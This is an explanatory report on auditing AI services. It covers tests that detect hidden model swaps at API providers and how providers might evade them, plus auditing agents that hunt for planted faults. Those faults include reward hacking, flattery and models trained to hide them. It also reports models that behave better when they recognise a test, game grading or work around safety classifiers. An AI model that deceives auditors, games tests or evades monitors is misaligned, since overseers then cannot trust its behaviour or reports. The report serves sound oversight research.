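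Let $s_i$ be the score of the service's answer to prompt $i$, and $s_{ij}$ the scores of the $m$ trusted answers. The service's answer has the rank

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j: s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i\,\#\{j: s_{ij} = s_i\}\Big),$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, and $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the service runs a cruder model that picks unlikely tokens more often, the ranks crowd towards 1. In a perfectly even spread of $n$ ranks, the $k$-th lowest, $r_{(k)}$, would lie at $(k-\tfrac12)/n$. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps between the actual and the even positions, plus a small constant:

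$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-\tfrac12}{n}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Zhu and colleagues drew 100 prompts at a time from real conversations with ChatGPT and limited Gao and colleagues' test to 100 answers as well. They also varied the share of requests that the imagined provider sent to the altered model, from none to all. The scores below are each test's power averaged over those shares.

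| Planted change | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, quantized to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden jailbreaking prompt, six cases | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests easily detected the hidden prompts, which were instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The rank-based test also detected fine-tuning (further training) on 500 examples within the first of five passes through the data, whether the examples were harmless or harmful.

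Both tests failed on the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The rank-based test did no better there than a test that ignored its data and raised an alarm 5 per cent of the time, which would score 0.05. An 8-bit copy may be so close to the original that few users would mind, but a host that charges for full precision and delivers 8 bits is still breaking its promise, and neither test would detect this from a hundred short answers.

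### Reading the probabilities

A model samples each token of its answer from a probability distribution, and the two tests above have to infer the probabilities from the sampled answers. Some endpoints provide these probabilities directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 164 of 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, returned the log probabilities of the most likely tokens on request.

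Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The same request gives slightly different numbers each time, because a server processes it together with other customers' requests and may use a different processor. The checker therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests before and after, and takes

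$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens seen and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. Shuffling shows how large $S$ would be by chance. It may seem odd that one letter could reveal a change in how a model answers medical questions, say, but fine-tuning or quantizing a model usually alters nearly all of its weights, which shifts the odds a little everywhere.

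To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, with changes ranging from large to very small. It fine-tunes the model on between 1 and 512 examples, deletes a fraction of the weights, or adds random noise to them. A detection method's score is the probability that it rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. On five models of up to 8 billion parameters, token-probability tracking scored 0.915, repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.67. The uncertainty ranges of tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's clearest advantage over the questions is price. At GPT-4.1's rates, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year for tracking and $332 for the algebra questions.

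The low price let the researchers monitor 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's, and counted a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability.

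These detections were not verified. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change. One was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 configuration codes. The two studies cover different months, so they do not contradict each other, but they suggest that many of the codes stand for differences that barely affect the output. If a provider rotates requests among the same hundred configurations every day, the rotation is part of the normal noise, and a test of this kind will correctly not flag it as a change.

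A provider can also disable this method. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter. This minimum blocks one-token requests. Nothing indicates that OpenAI did this to stop monitoring, but checkers who rely on token probabilities need the provider to keep offering them.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

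In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) aimed for similar sensitivity without access to probabilities. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), relies on *Border Inputs*, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

Before it picks a token, a model gives each candidate a score $z_i$, called a logit. The temperature $\tau$ determines how the scores become probabilities:

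$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

When only two tokens are likely, the first has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau})$, where $\Delta$ is how far its logit exceeds the second's and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a high temperature, the second token is often chosen. As the temperature falls towards zero, the first token's probability approaches one, unless the logits are exactly equal, in which case each token keeps a probability of one half.

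Now suppose that someone alters the model slightly and the lead shifts by a small amount $\delta$. The probability $p$ moves by about $p(1-p)\,\delta/\tau$. A single observation of which token came out has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The squared ratio of signal to noise for one request is therefore

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\left[p(1-p)\,\delta/\tau\right]^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{\tau^2}.$$

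When the tokens tie, $p$ is one half at every temperature, so the ratio equals $\delta^2/4\tau^2$, which grows without limit as $\tau$ falls. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-|\Delta|/\tau}$, much faster than $\tau^2$ does, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of tied tokens and almost any direction of change in the weights. They also prove that, for small changes, this ratio determines how well the best possible test can do.

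At a temperature of 1, a shift of 0.05 in the lead moves a tied token's probability from 50 to 51.2 per cent, and a checker would need about 12,500 requests to detect that reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, the same shift moves the probability from 50 to 99.3 per cent, which a handful of requests will reveal. If one token already leads by a full point, the shift has no observable effect at a temperature of 0.01.

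Exact ties between scores are common, although they should almost never happen between real numbers. This is probably because computers round the scores and because noise on busy servers makes either of two nearly tied scores come out higher.

To find prompts whose two most likely first tokens are tied (Border Inputs), the checker sends many very short prompts, most of them a single token, three times each at the lowest temperature the service allows. It lists every prompt that produces two different first tokens. Three tries are a compromise. Two tries of an evenly tied prompt give different tokens only half the time and three do so three-quarters of the time, but each extra try adds a request for every prompt without a tie. If one prompt in a hundred is a Border Input, finding one takes about 400 requests with two or three tries per prompt and 456 with four. The checker then sends each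 listed prompt 50 more times to record which tokens it produces and how often.

**Checking for a change.** Later, the checker sends the same prompts again at the same temperature and compares the tokens. In its simplest form, the rule is to report a change if any token turns up in one period and not in the other. Suppose a prompt used to produce "The" and "I" equally often, and ten new requests all produce "The". If nothing has changed, ten identical answers have a probability of

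$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{512} \approx 0.2\%.$$

The checker can be fairly confident that the tie has broken, although someone who ran this check daily would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The tie also has to be close to even. A prompt that produces "The" 80 per cent of the time can pass the search, but it gives ten identical answers 11 per cent of the time even when the model has not changed. The 50 reference answers are used to identify such prompts.

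The simple rule does not work with very few requests. Three answers to an evenly tied prompt are all the same a quarter of the time, so with five prompts and three answers each, about three checks in four would give a false alarm. Chauvin and colleagues instead measured the total variation distance for each prompt and averaged it over the five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. For evenly tied prompts, the average is about 0.25 when nothing has changed, 0.5 when one of the two tokens has vanished and 1 when both have.

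### How B3IT performed

On TinyChange, this time with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT scored 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to run at zero temperature, scored 0.61 at about the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step on a single example. Token-probability tracking was still somewhat better, as expected, because it uses more information from the model.

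The method can work on a commercial service only if Border Inputs can be found there. The researchers searched 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one Border Input on 73 per cent of them using 1,000 prompts per endpoint. Doubling the number of prompts and including models that reason before they answer raised the share to 78 per cent. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the checker could not see the first token. The search excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the results mostly apply to cheap models.

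A prompt that was a Border Input on one host's copy of a model was more likely than other prompts to be a Border Input on another host's copy, with an odds ratio of 2.4. Between different models the odds ratio was 1.07, close to no relation. A checker therefore has to search for new Border Inputs for each model, but for the same reason a substituted model is unlikely to share the original's Border Inputs.

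In a separate, smaller monitoring trial, the researchers found Border Inputs on 53 of 93 endpoints from an earlier list. They checked those 53 once a day for 23 days, using five prompts with three answers each. They counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this criterion. It probably misses subtle changes, because the distance only just reaches 0.5 when one token drops out of an even tie.

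One of the eight changes has outside confirmation. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different and larger model. Two more changes, in other hosts' copies of a DeepSeek model, happened around the time Together replaced its own copy and may have had a similar cause. The other five remain unexplained. So far, the evidence that B3IT works is strong for small models with deliberately introduced changes but weak for live services, where nobody knows how many changes it missed.

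### When the provider adapts

These results assume that the provider treats the checker like any other customer. A provider with something to hide could serve the substitute only some of the time. If a share $q$ of requests goes to the substitute, whose answers follow $A(y \mid x)$, the checker sees the mixture

$$Q(y \mid x) = (1-q)\,P(y \mid x) + q\,A(y \mid x).$$

This weakens B3IT in particular. Suppose the substitute always answers "The" to the prompt above and receives a fifth of the traffic. "The" then appears 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the chance of ten identical answers rises only from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. If the substitute instead always gives a token that the original never gave, that token has an 89 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten requests. Zhu and colleagues designed their test with mixtures in mind, and the averages in the table above include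 mixtures, but a provider that diverts only a few per cent of requests would probably avoid detection by that test as well.

Providers could also recognise the checker, since hardly any real customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token back. A provider could answer such requests from the original model, or from stored results, and give everyone else the substitute. Chauvin and colleagues, in their work on token probabilities, reply that stored answers would leave inconsistencies elsewhere, and that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that had failed to announce an update. That may deter a large company but seems less likely to deter an anonymous reseller. The rank-based test is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary users' prompts, once each. However, Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows the method. Such a provider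 could send the original model only the prompts on which the substitute's ranks would look odd.

The hardest case is a provider that learns which prompts the checker uses and tunes the new system to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no test based on probing can defeat a provider that has optimised against its probes. They suggest keeping two sets of prompts, one public so that others can repeat the check, and one private that changes over time. If only the private prompts show a change, the provider has probably adapted to the public ones. The private requests should also come from varied accounts, addresses and regions. Border Inputs could suit this scheme, since many endpoints have dozens of them and each checker can find a secret set. However, a stream of one-token prompts would still be conspicuous.

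### Proof from the provider's own hardware

The alternative is *attestation*, in which the provider proves what it is running. Some processors contain a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area where a program runs out of reach of the machine's other software. The provider loads the model's weights and settings into this area, and the hardware issues a signed report identifying them. A key tied to that report then signs each answer. An auditor who recorded the report during an audit can later check whether a customer's answer came from the same configuration, without seeing the weights.

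Attestation counters the evasions above if customers check the signatures. Tuning a new model to imitate the old one's outputs would not hide the change, because the attestation report depends on which model the provider loaded, not on how that model behaves. If the provider diverted a request to a substitute, the response would carry a different signature or none.

But attestation requires the provider to take part. Ristea and Mavroudis add that it needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI services. It also fails if the provider controls the whole chain of attestation, including the part that certifies the hardware. An attestation report covers only what the provider put inside the sealed area, so a filter or a document store on another server could still change unnoticed.

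Zero-knowledge proofs would let the provider prove mathematically that a model with a given hash produced the answer, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in hardware. According to Chauvin and colleagues' paper on token probabilities, a 2024 system called zkLLM took several minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chat service. A later method, TOPLOC, verifies answers with much less computation but still needs the provider's cooperation.

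The fingerprint data also suggest a practical problem with strict attestation. If one dated model name runs on more than a hundred configurations in two months, attestation could produce over a hundred different reports for it, and the auditor would have to decide which differences matter. Attestation would suit a regulator that can oblige a company to cooperate and keep the important components unchanged. A researcher or customer without that power has to rely on probing, which can detect ordinary updates and careless substitutions but not substitutions by a company determined to hide them.

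### From a change to a failure

The tests in this section can correctly detect a change that harms nobody. When Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral 7B on a Hugging Face service with their own copy, Model Equality Testing reported a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in fewer than one in five. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put the space back, Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 21 per cent of trials. Similarly, one of the 37 changes that token-probability tracking found was probably a superficial edit to how the service spells out tokens, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

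Some services, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow APIs, resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not offer it, and do not disclose where their answers come from. The paper identified 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers and tested three, with eight models on each. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8 per cent of the time through Google and about 37 per cent of the time through each of the three resellers. Anyone who paid for Gemini 2.5 Flash and relied on the resellers' answers experienced a failure, whatever the cause.

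Zhang and colleagues compared the answers from the 24 endpoints with the typical answers of known models, a technique called fingerprinting (unrelated to OpenAI's codes). Eleven endpoints did not match the model they advertised, and three more were noticeably far from it. The researchers treat a match with some other model as support for substitution but not proof, because fingerprinting is probabilistic and an unstable service can also give strange answers. A mismatch also does not show that the seller meant to deceive, since its own supplier may have deceived it.

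Most changes are more serious than a missing space and less serious than a medical score cut by more than half, and the size of the statistical signal does not measure how serious a change is. Together's replacement of Mistral 7B was easy for B3IT to detect because it was a complete change of model. Together had announced the change, and the replacement was newer and twice the size. A customer whose software depended on the old model's exact behavior may still have been worse off, and could find out only by running their own tasks on the new model.

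## Experiments with automated auditors and planted misbehaviour

A test that checks whether a model has changed cannot find a fault the model has had since launch, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Researchers look for such faults with *auditing agents*, AI agents that plan and run tests of another model and report what they find.

When an auditing agent reports no faults in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the agent missed something. Researchers therefore train a known fault into a model and check whether an auditor that has not been told about it can find it. Some early experiments used human auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its own grading. People cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer,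 but an AI agent can start each investigation afresh.

### How an auditing agent works

The best-known auditing agent is Petri, which Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for AI evaluation, so that Petri would not depend on any AI developer. Meridian Labs now works on it with the Red Team of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Meridian's *Inspect Petri*. By May 2026, Petri had reached version 3.0.9.

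An audit uses an auditor model, a target model and a judge model. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the process with an example about mental health.

1. **Hypothesis.** A person writes a short "seed instruction", or picks one of more than 170 that come with Petri. In the example, the seed tells the auditor to play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support the user's destructive plans. An add-on, which Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes, can write the seeds from a description of the behaviour.
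2. **Scenario.** The auditor writes the target's system prompt, a first message from the user and, if needed, a list of tools. The tools are imaginary, and the auditor makes up a result whenever the target calls one. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night.
3. **Conversation.** The target replies, and the auditor reads the reply and decides what to send next, for up to 30 turns by default. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does.
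4. **Judging.** The judge reads the whole transcript and gives scores from 1 to 10, with reasons that cite particular messages. Petri has 38 built-in scales. Some of them rate the audit itself, such as whether the scenario was valid and realistic, and Meridian Labs advises checking these before trusting the others.
5. **Report.** The person gets the scores, the reasons and the transcript, and can revise the seed and run the audit again.

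Returning to an earlier point in a conversation and trying a different branch makes the auditor better at finding a behaviour but worse at measuring how common it is. If a target gives in to one request in ten, an auditor that tries ten independent branches has a 65 per cent chance of seeing it give in at least once.

### Fifty-six models with hidden faults

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which tools help an auditing agent. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user or promoting itself, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the context. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another gives nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic, and another responds to impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected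 answers into its code.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, but no demonstrations of it.

After this training, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked. To make them harder to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues ran an automated attack that extracted confessions, and had another model rewrite those answers to remove anything revealing. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalised the original confessions, and it worked better. Combining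 fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models. All of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then named ten behaviours that the target might have. A run succeeded if a classifier model matched any of the ten to the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of over 11,000 investigations. In the simplest set, the agent could only chat with the target and write its system prompt. Each of the other sets added one tool.

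| Added tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | Supplies 50 earlier Petri audits of the same target | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without a helper | As in the next three rows, but the agent writes every prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Fixes the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
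| User sampling, with a helper | Makes the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Makes the target continue plain text outside any chat | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the target's internal computations to favour honest answers | 22.3% |

The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all on the target and gives the agent the results.

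Honesty steering is one of the study's five white-box tools, which read or alter the target's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. On average, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents with supervised fine-tuning, the easiest group, and 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations with KTO, the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with a helper did best on document-trained models, at 86.6 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and 82.6 per cent with KTO.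 This is unsurprising, because these models learned their behaviour from plain text and the tool has them continue plain text. The tool's high overall score therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted the faults.

Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so the success rates measure sensitivity but not specificity. Even in a successful run, nine of the ten guesses may be wrong. Someone using the same agent on an unfamiliar model would have to work out which of its ten guesses, if any, were right.

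### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Some tools' output contained good evidence of the fault but did not make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations for it.

Agents often fail to make good use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without a helper, it never used text completion. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

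A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many questions of their own as other agents did, and in half of these runs they pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised. The summaries helped the agent notice that a target deferred to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it noticed a target's strong concern for animals less often (37 of 64 runs, down from 60). The summaries came from Petri's first version, whose seeds mostly concerned sabotage and other high-stakes situations. Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

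Finally, agents may misread the evidence. One model grew peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this behaviour directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user. In the model that faked solutions to programming problems, a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into features that people can label, found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked only general coding questions and missed the fault.

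In other cases a tool helped considerably. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. However, the researchers had developed their tools on 12 models that included this one, so the tools may do less well on a new model. Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

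### How the auditor changes the score

AuditBench measures how often an agent names the right fault, but people who use Petri often want a score they can compare between models or over time. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far Petri's scores depend on the material available to the auditor.

Slater and colleagues studied three behaviours in coding agents. In *harmful compliance*, the target model follows harmful instructions that arrive among harmless tasks. In *reward hacking*, it uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. In *sycophancy*, it supports a bad code change because the user insists. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. An auditor had either no extra material, a real open-source codebase, or transcripts of the target's performance on a published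 benchmark for a similar behaviour. They ran 20 audits of each combination and averaged the scores of three judge models.

The material had a large effect on reward hacking:

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
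| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

To summarise the effect over all four pairs, the researchers fitted a model in which the odds that a score $Y$ exceeds a mark $k$ are

$$\frac{P(Y>k)}{P(Y\le k)} = e^{\eta-\theta_k}.$$

Here $\theta_k$ reflects how hard it is to exceed that mark, and $\eta$ depends on the material and on the pair of models. Changing the material multiplies the odds of exceeding a mark by the same factor at every mark. The factor was 24.7 for transcripts (95 per cent interval 12.4 to 49.2) and 0.28 for the codebase (0.15 to 0.52). If an auditor without extra material had a 10 per cent chance of producing a score above some mark, transcripts would raise the chance to about 73 per cent.

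The auditors that received transcripts had also received the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, it produced most of the same increase. The auditor had probably learned what kind of cheating to invite, rather than how this particular target tends to cheat. The transcripts had no such effect when the researchers switched to another team's reward-hacking scenarios, but a library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

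For harmful compliance and sycophancy, the researchers found no consistent effect, though 20 audits per combination could easily miss a moderate one. Scores did shift for some individual pairs. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, access to the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. A customer comparing the two models on sycophancy would therefore rank them differently depending on whether the auditor had the codebase.

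It is unclear why the codebase reduced reward hacking. It may have restricted the auditor to a scenario that gave the target little reason to cheat, or the target may cheat less when a task looks real. The judges rated the scenarios as clearly more realistic in the two pairs where scores fell most, which fits the second explanation. But the scores in the other two pairs were already close to the minimum, so they could not have fallen much.

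A different auditing agent can change the result even more. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduces an auditor that operates real command-line products, such as Claude Code, whereas Petri simulates the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a harm-and-risk score of 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR. Adding ANCHOR's tasks, ANCHOR's role-playing instructions and a stronger auditor model to Petri did not close the gap, as the best version produced a score of 12.9. *ANCHOR* attributes the remaining difference to its specially trained auditor and software design, although the real tools may also have contributed.

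A Petri score therefore depends on the auditor, the judge and the materials as well as the target. To compare two models, a checker has to keep everything else the same. This is difficult over several months if the auditor and the judge are hosted models, because their providers can change them without changing their names. Running open-weight models on one's own hardware avoids this problem. Slater and colleagues also recommend trying several auditors before starting a study.

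### Real faults and artificial ones

Petri's auditor writes the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results, so it may produce a failure that no customer would encounter. A high score counts as detection, but verifying the failure requires testing for it without the auditor. For example, if Petri reported that the model behind Larch fakes its test results, the programmer could give Larch itself several bugs that cannot be fixed and check the code it returns.

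Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal workings, while a natural fault may be more spread out. But they also trained their models to hide the fault, whereas a shop's chatbot that has the wrong refund policy will state it to anyone who asks.

The AuditBench faults are also all in the weights, but a deployed system can fail because of its other parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, gives an example. When Fable's filters detect certain sensitive topics, they pass the request to an older model. With these filters, the system scored slightly worse on Anthropic's behavioural audit than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests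 that the newer one would have refused.

Audits of this kind cannot reliably find very rare faults. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor needs about 30,000 audits for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. It also acknowledges that its audit only thinly covers very long tasks and situations with several agents.

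### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave better than it would with a customer. The simplest check is to read what the model writes. In the study by Slater and colleagues, the judges gave most transcripts the lowest score for test awareness. Anthropic, by contrast, reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed such awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

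A model can also recognise that it is being tested without writing this down. To look for this, Anthropic gives an investigator model tools for reading the target's activations, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations link awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of audit transcripts scored 6 or above, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

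These percentages do not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not measuring this. The company has measured it for at least one earlier model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, but had little effect on other tests.

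The effect can also be measured from outside. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which models were given a programming task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a behavioural benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice describes it as very tentative. It may also understate the effect, because the model could have suspected a test even without the line. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of peralice's other traps, but it exploited flaws in the grading of an ordinary programming task. It may therefore have cheated less on the traps partly because it recognised them.

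The main response to test awareness has been to make audits look more like real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against it, and the current version can filter out auditor messages that seem unrealistic. A newer add-on, Dish, replaces part of the simulation. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the target runs inside a real coding product in a sealed environment, with the product's own system prompt and tools, and the auditor acts as the user. Meridian Labs expect the results to be closer to the deployed agent's behaviour because the target has less invented material to notice.

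Scenarios can also come from real usage, and Slater and colleagues suggest giving auditors conversations with personal details removed. A business could take these from its own records, but most outside researchers don't have access to any. The results Slater and colleagues got with codebases also complicate the case for realism, because a drop in bad behaviour may mean that the model behaves well in realistic settings or that the auditor has become worse at provoking it.

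### What an outsider can run

Petri needs only black-box access if the endpoint accepts system prompts and tool definitions. In a consumer app, where the company supplies both, an auditor can only play the user. Dish needs access to the model and a copy of the product's harness that the checker can run.

The three best tools in AuditBench count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but they need more control over the input than many services allow. Petri leaves prefilling off by default because many leading models no longer permit it. Text completion and user sampling bypass the usual chat format, which is possible with open weights but usually not with a closed commercial model. For such a model, the most comparable AuditBench result is the 35.5 per cent the agent achieved with ordinary chat. A helper that writes many varied chat messages might improve on this, but AuditBench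 did not test one.

Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, steering and Anthropic's measure of unspoken test awareness all need white-box access. Outsiders can use such tools on a downloaded open-weight model, though a hosted version may differ from the downloaded one. In an earlier auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

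Safeguards can obstruct an audit even when the auditor has sufficient access. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor in the harmful-compliance tests, its provider flagged the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them, except when the auditor had the codebase, so Slater and colleagues had to drop it from this part of their analysis. They also replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused to grade many of the transcripts. Meridian Labs warn that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, so an outsider who audits without the provider's agreement may lose access before finishing.

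## Experiments on finding the step where an agent failed

An agent that fails, whether in an audit or at real work, leaves a transcript that may run to a hundred steps, and the mistake that caused the failure may look harmless. *Automated failure attribution* uses software, usually a language model, to read the transcript and identify the agent and the step responsible. This is only part of attribution in the sense used so far, because someone still has to work out whether the model, its instructions or a tool caused the mistake at that step.

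### The earliest decisive error

Suppose a firm asks a team of agents what it spent on servers from April to June this year.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the April, May and June invoices |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports £4,100, £3,900 and £4,300, but the June invoice is last year's |
| 3 | Calculator | Adds the figures to get £12,300 |
| 4 | Planner | Asks for a check against the bank statement |
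| 5 | Searcher | Reports payments of £13,300 |
| 6 | Planner | Decides that the extra £1,000 must be a late fee |
| 7 | Writer | Tells the firm that it spent £12,300 |

The wrong invoice at step 2 causes the wrong answer at step 7. The first visible sign of the error is the mismatch at step 5.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error *decisive* if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run after someone corrects a mistake at step $t$, the step to find is

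$$t^* = \min\{t : \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds}\}.$$

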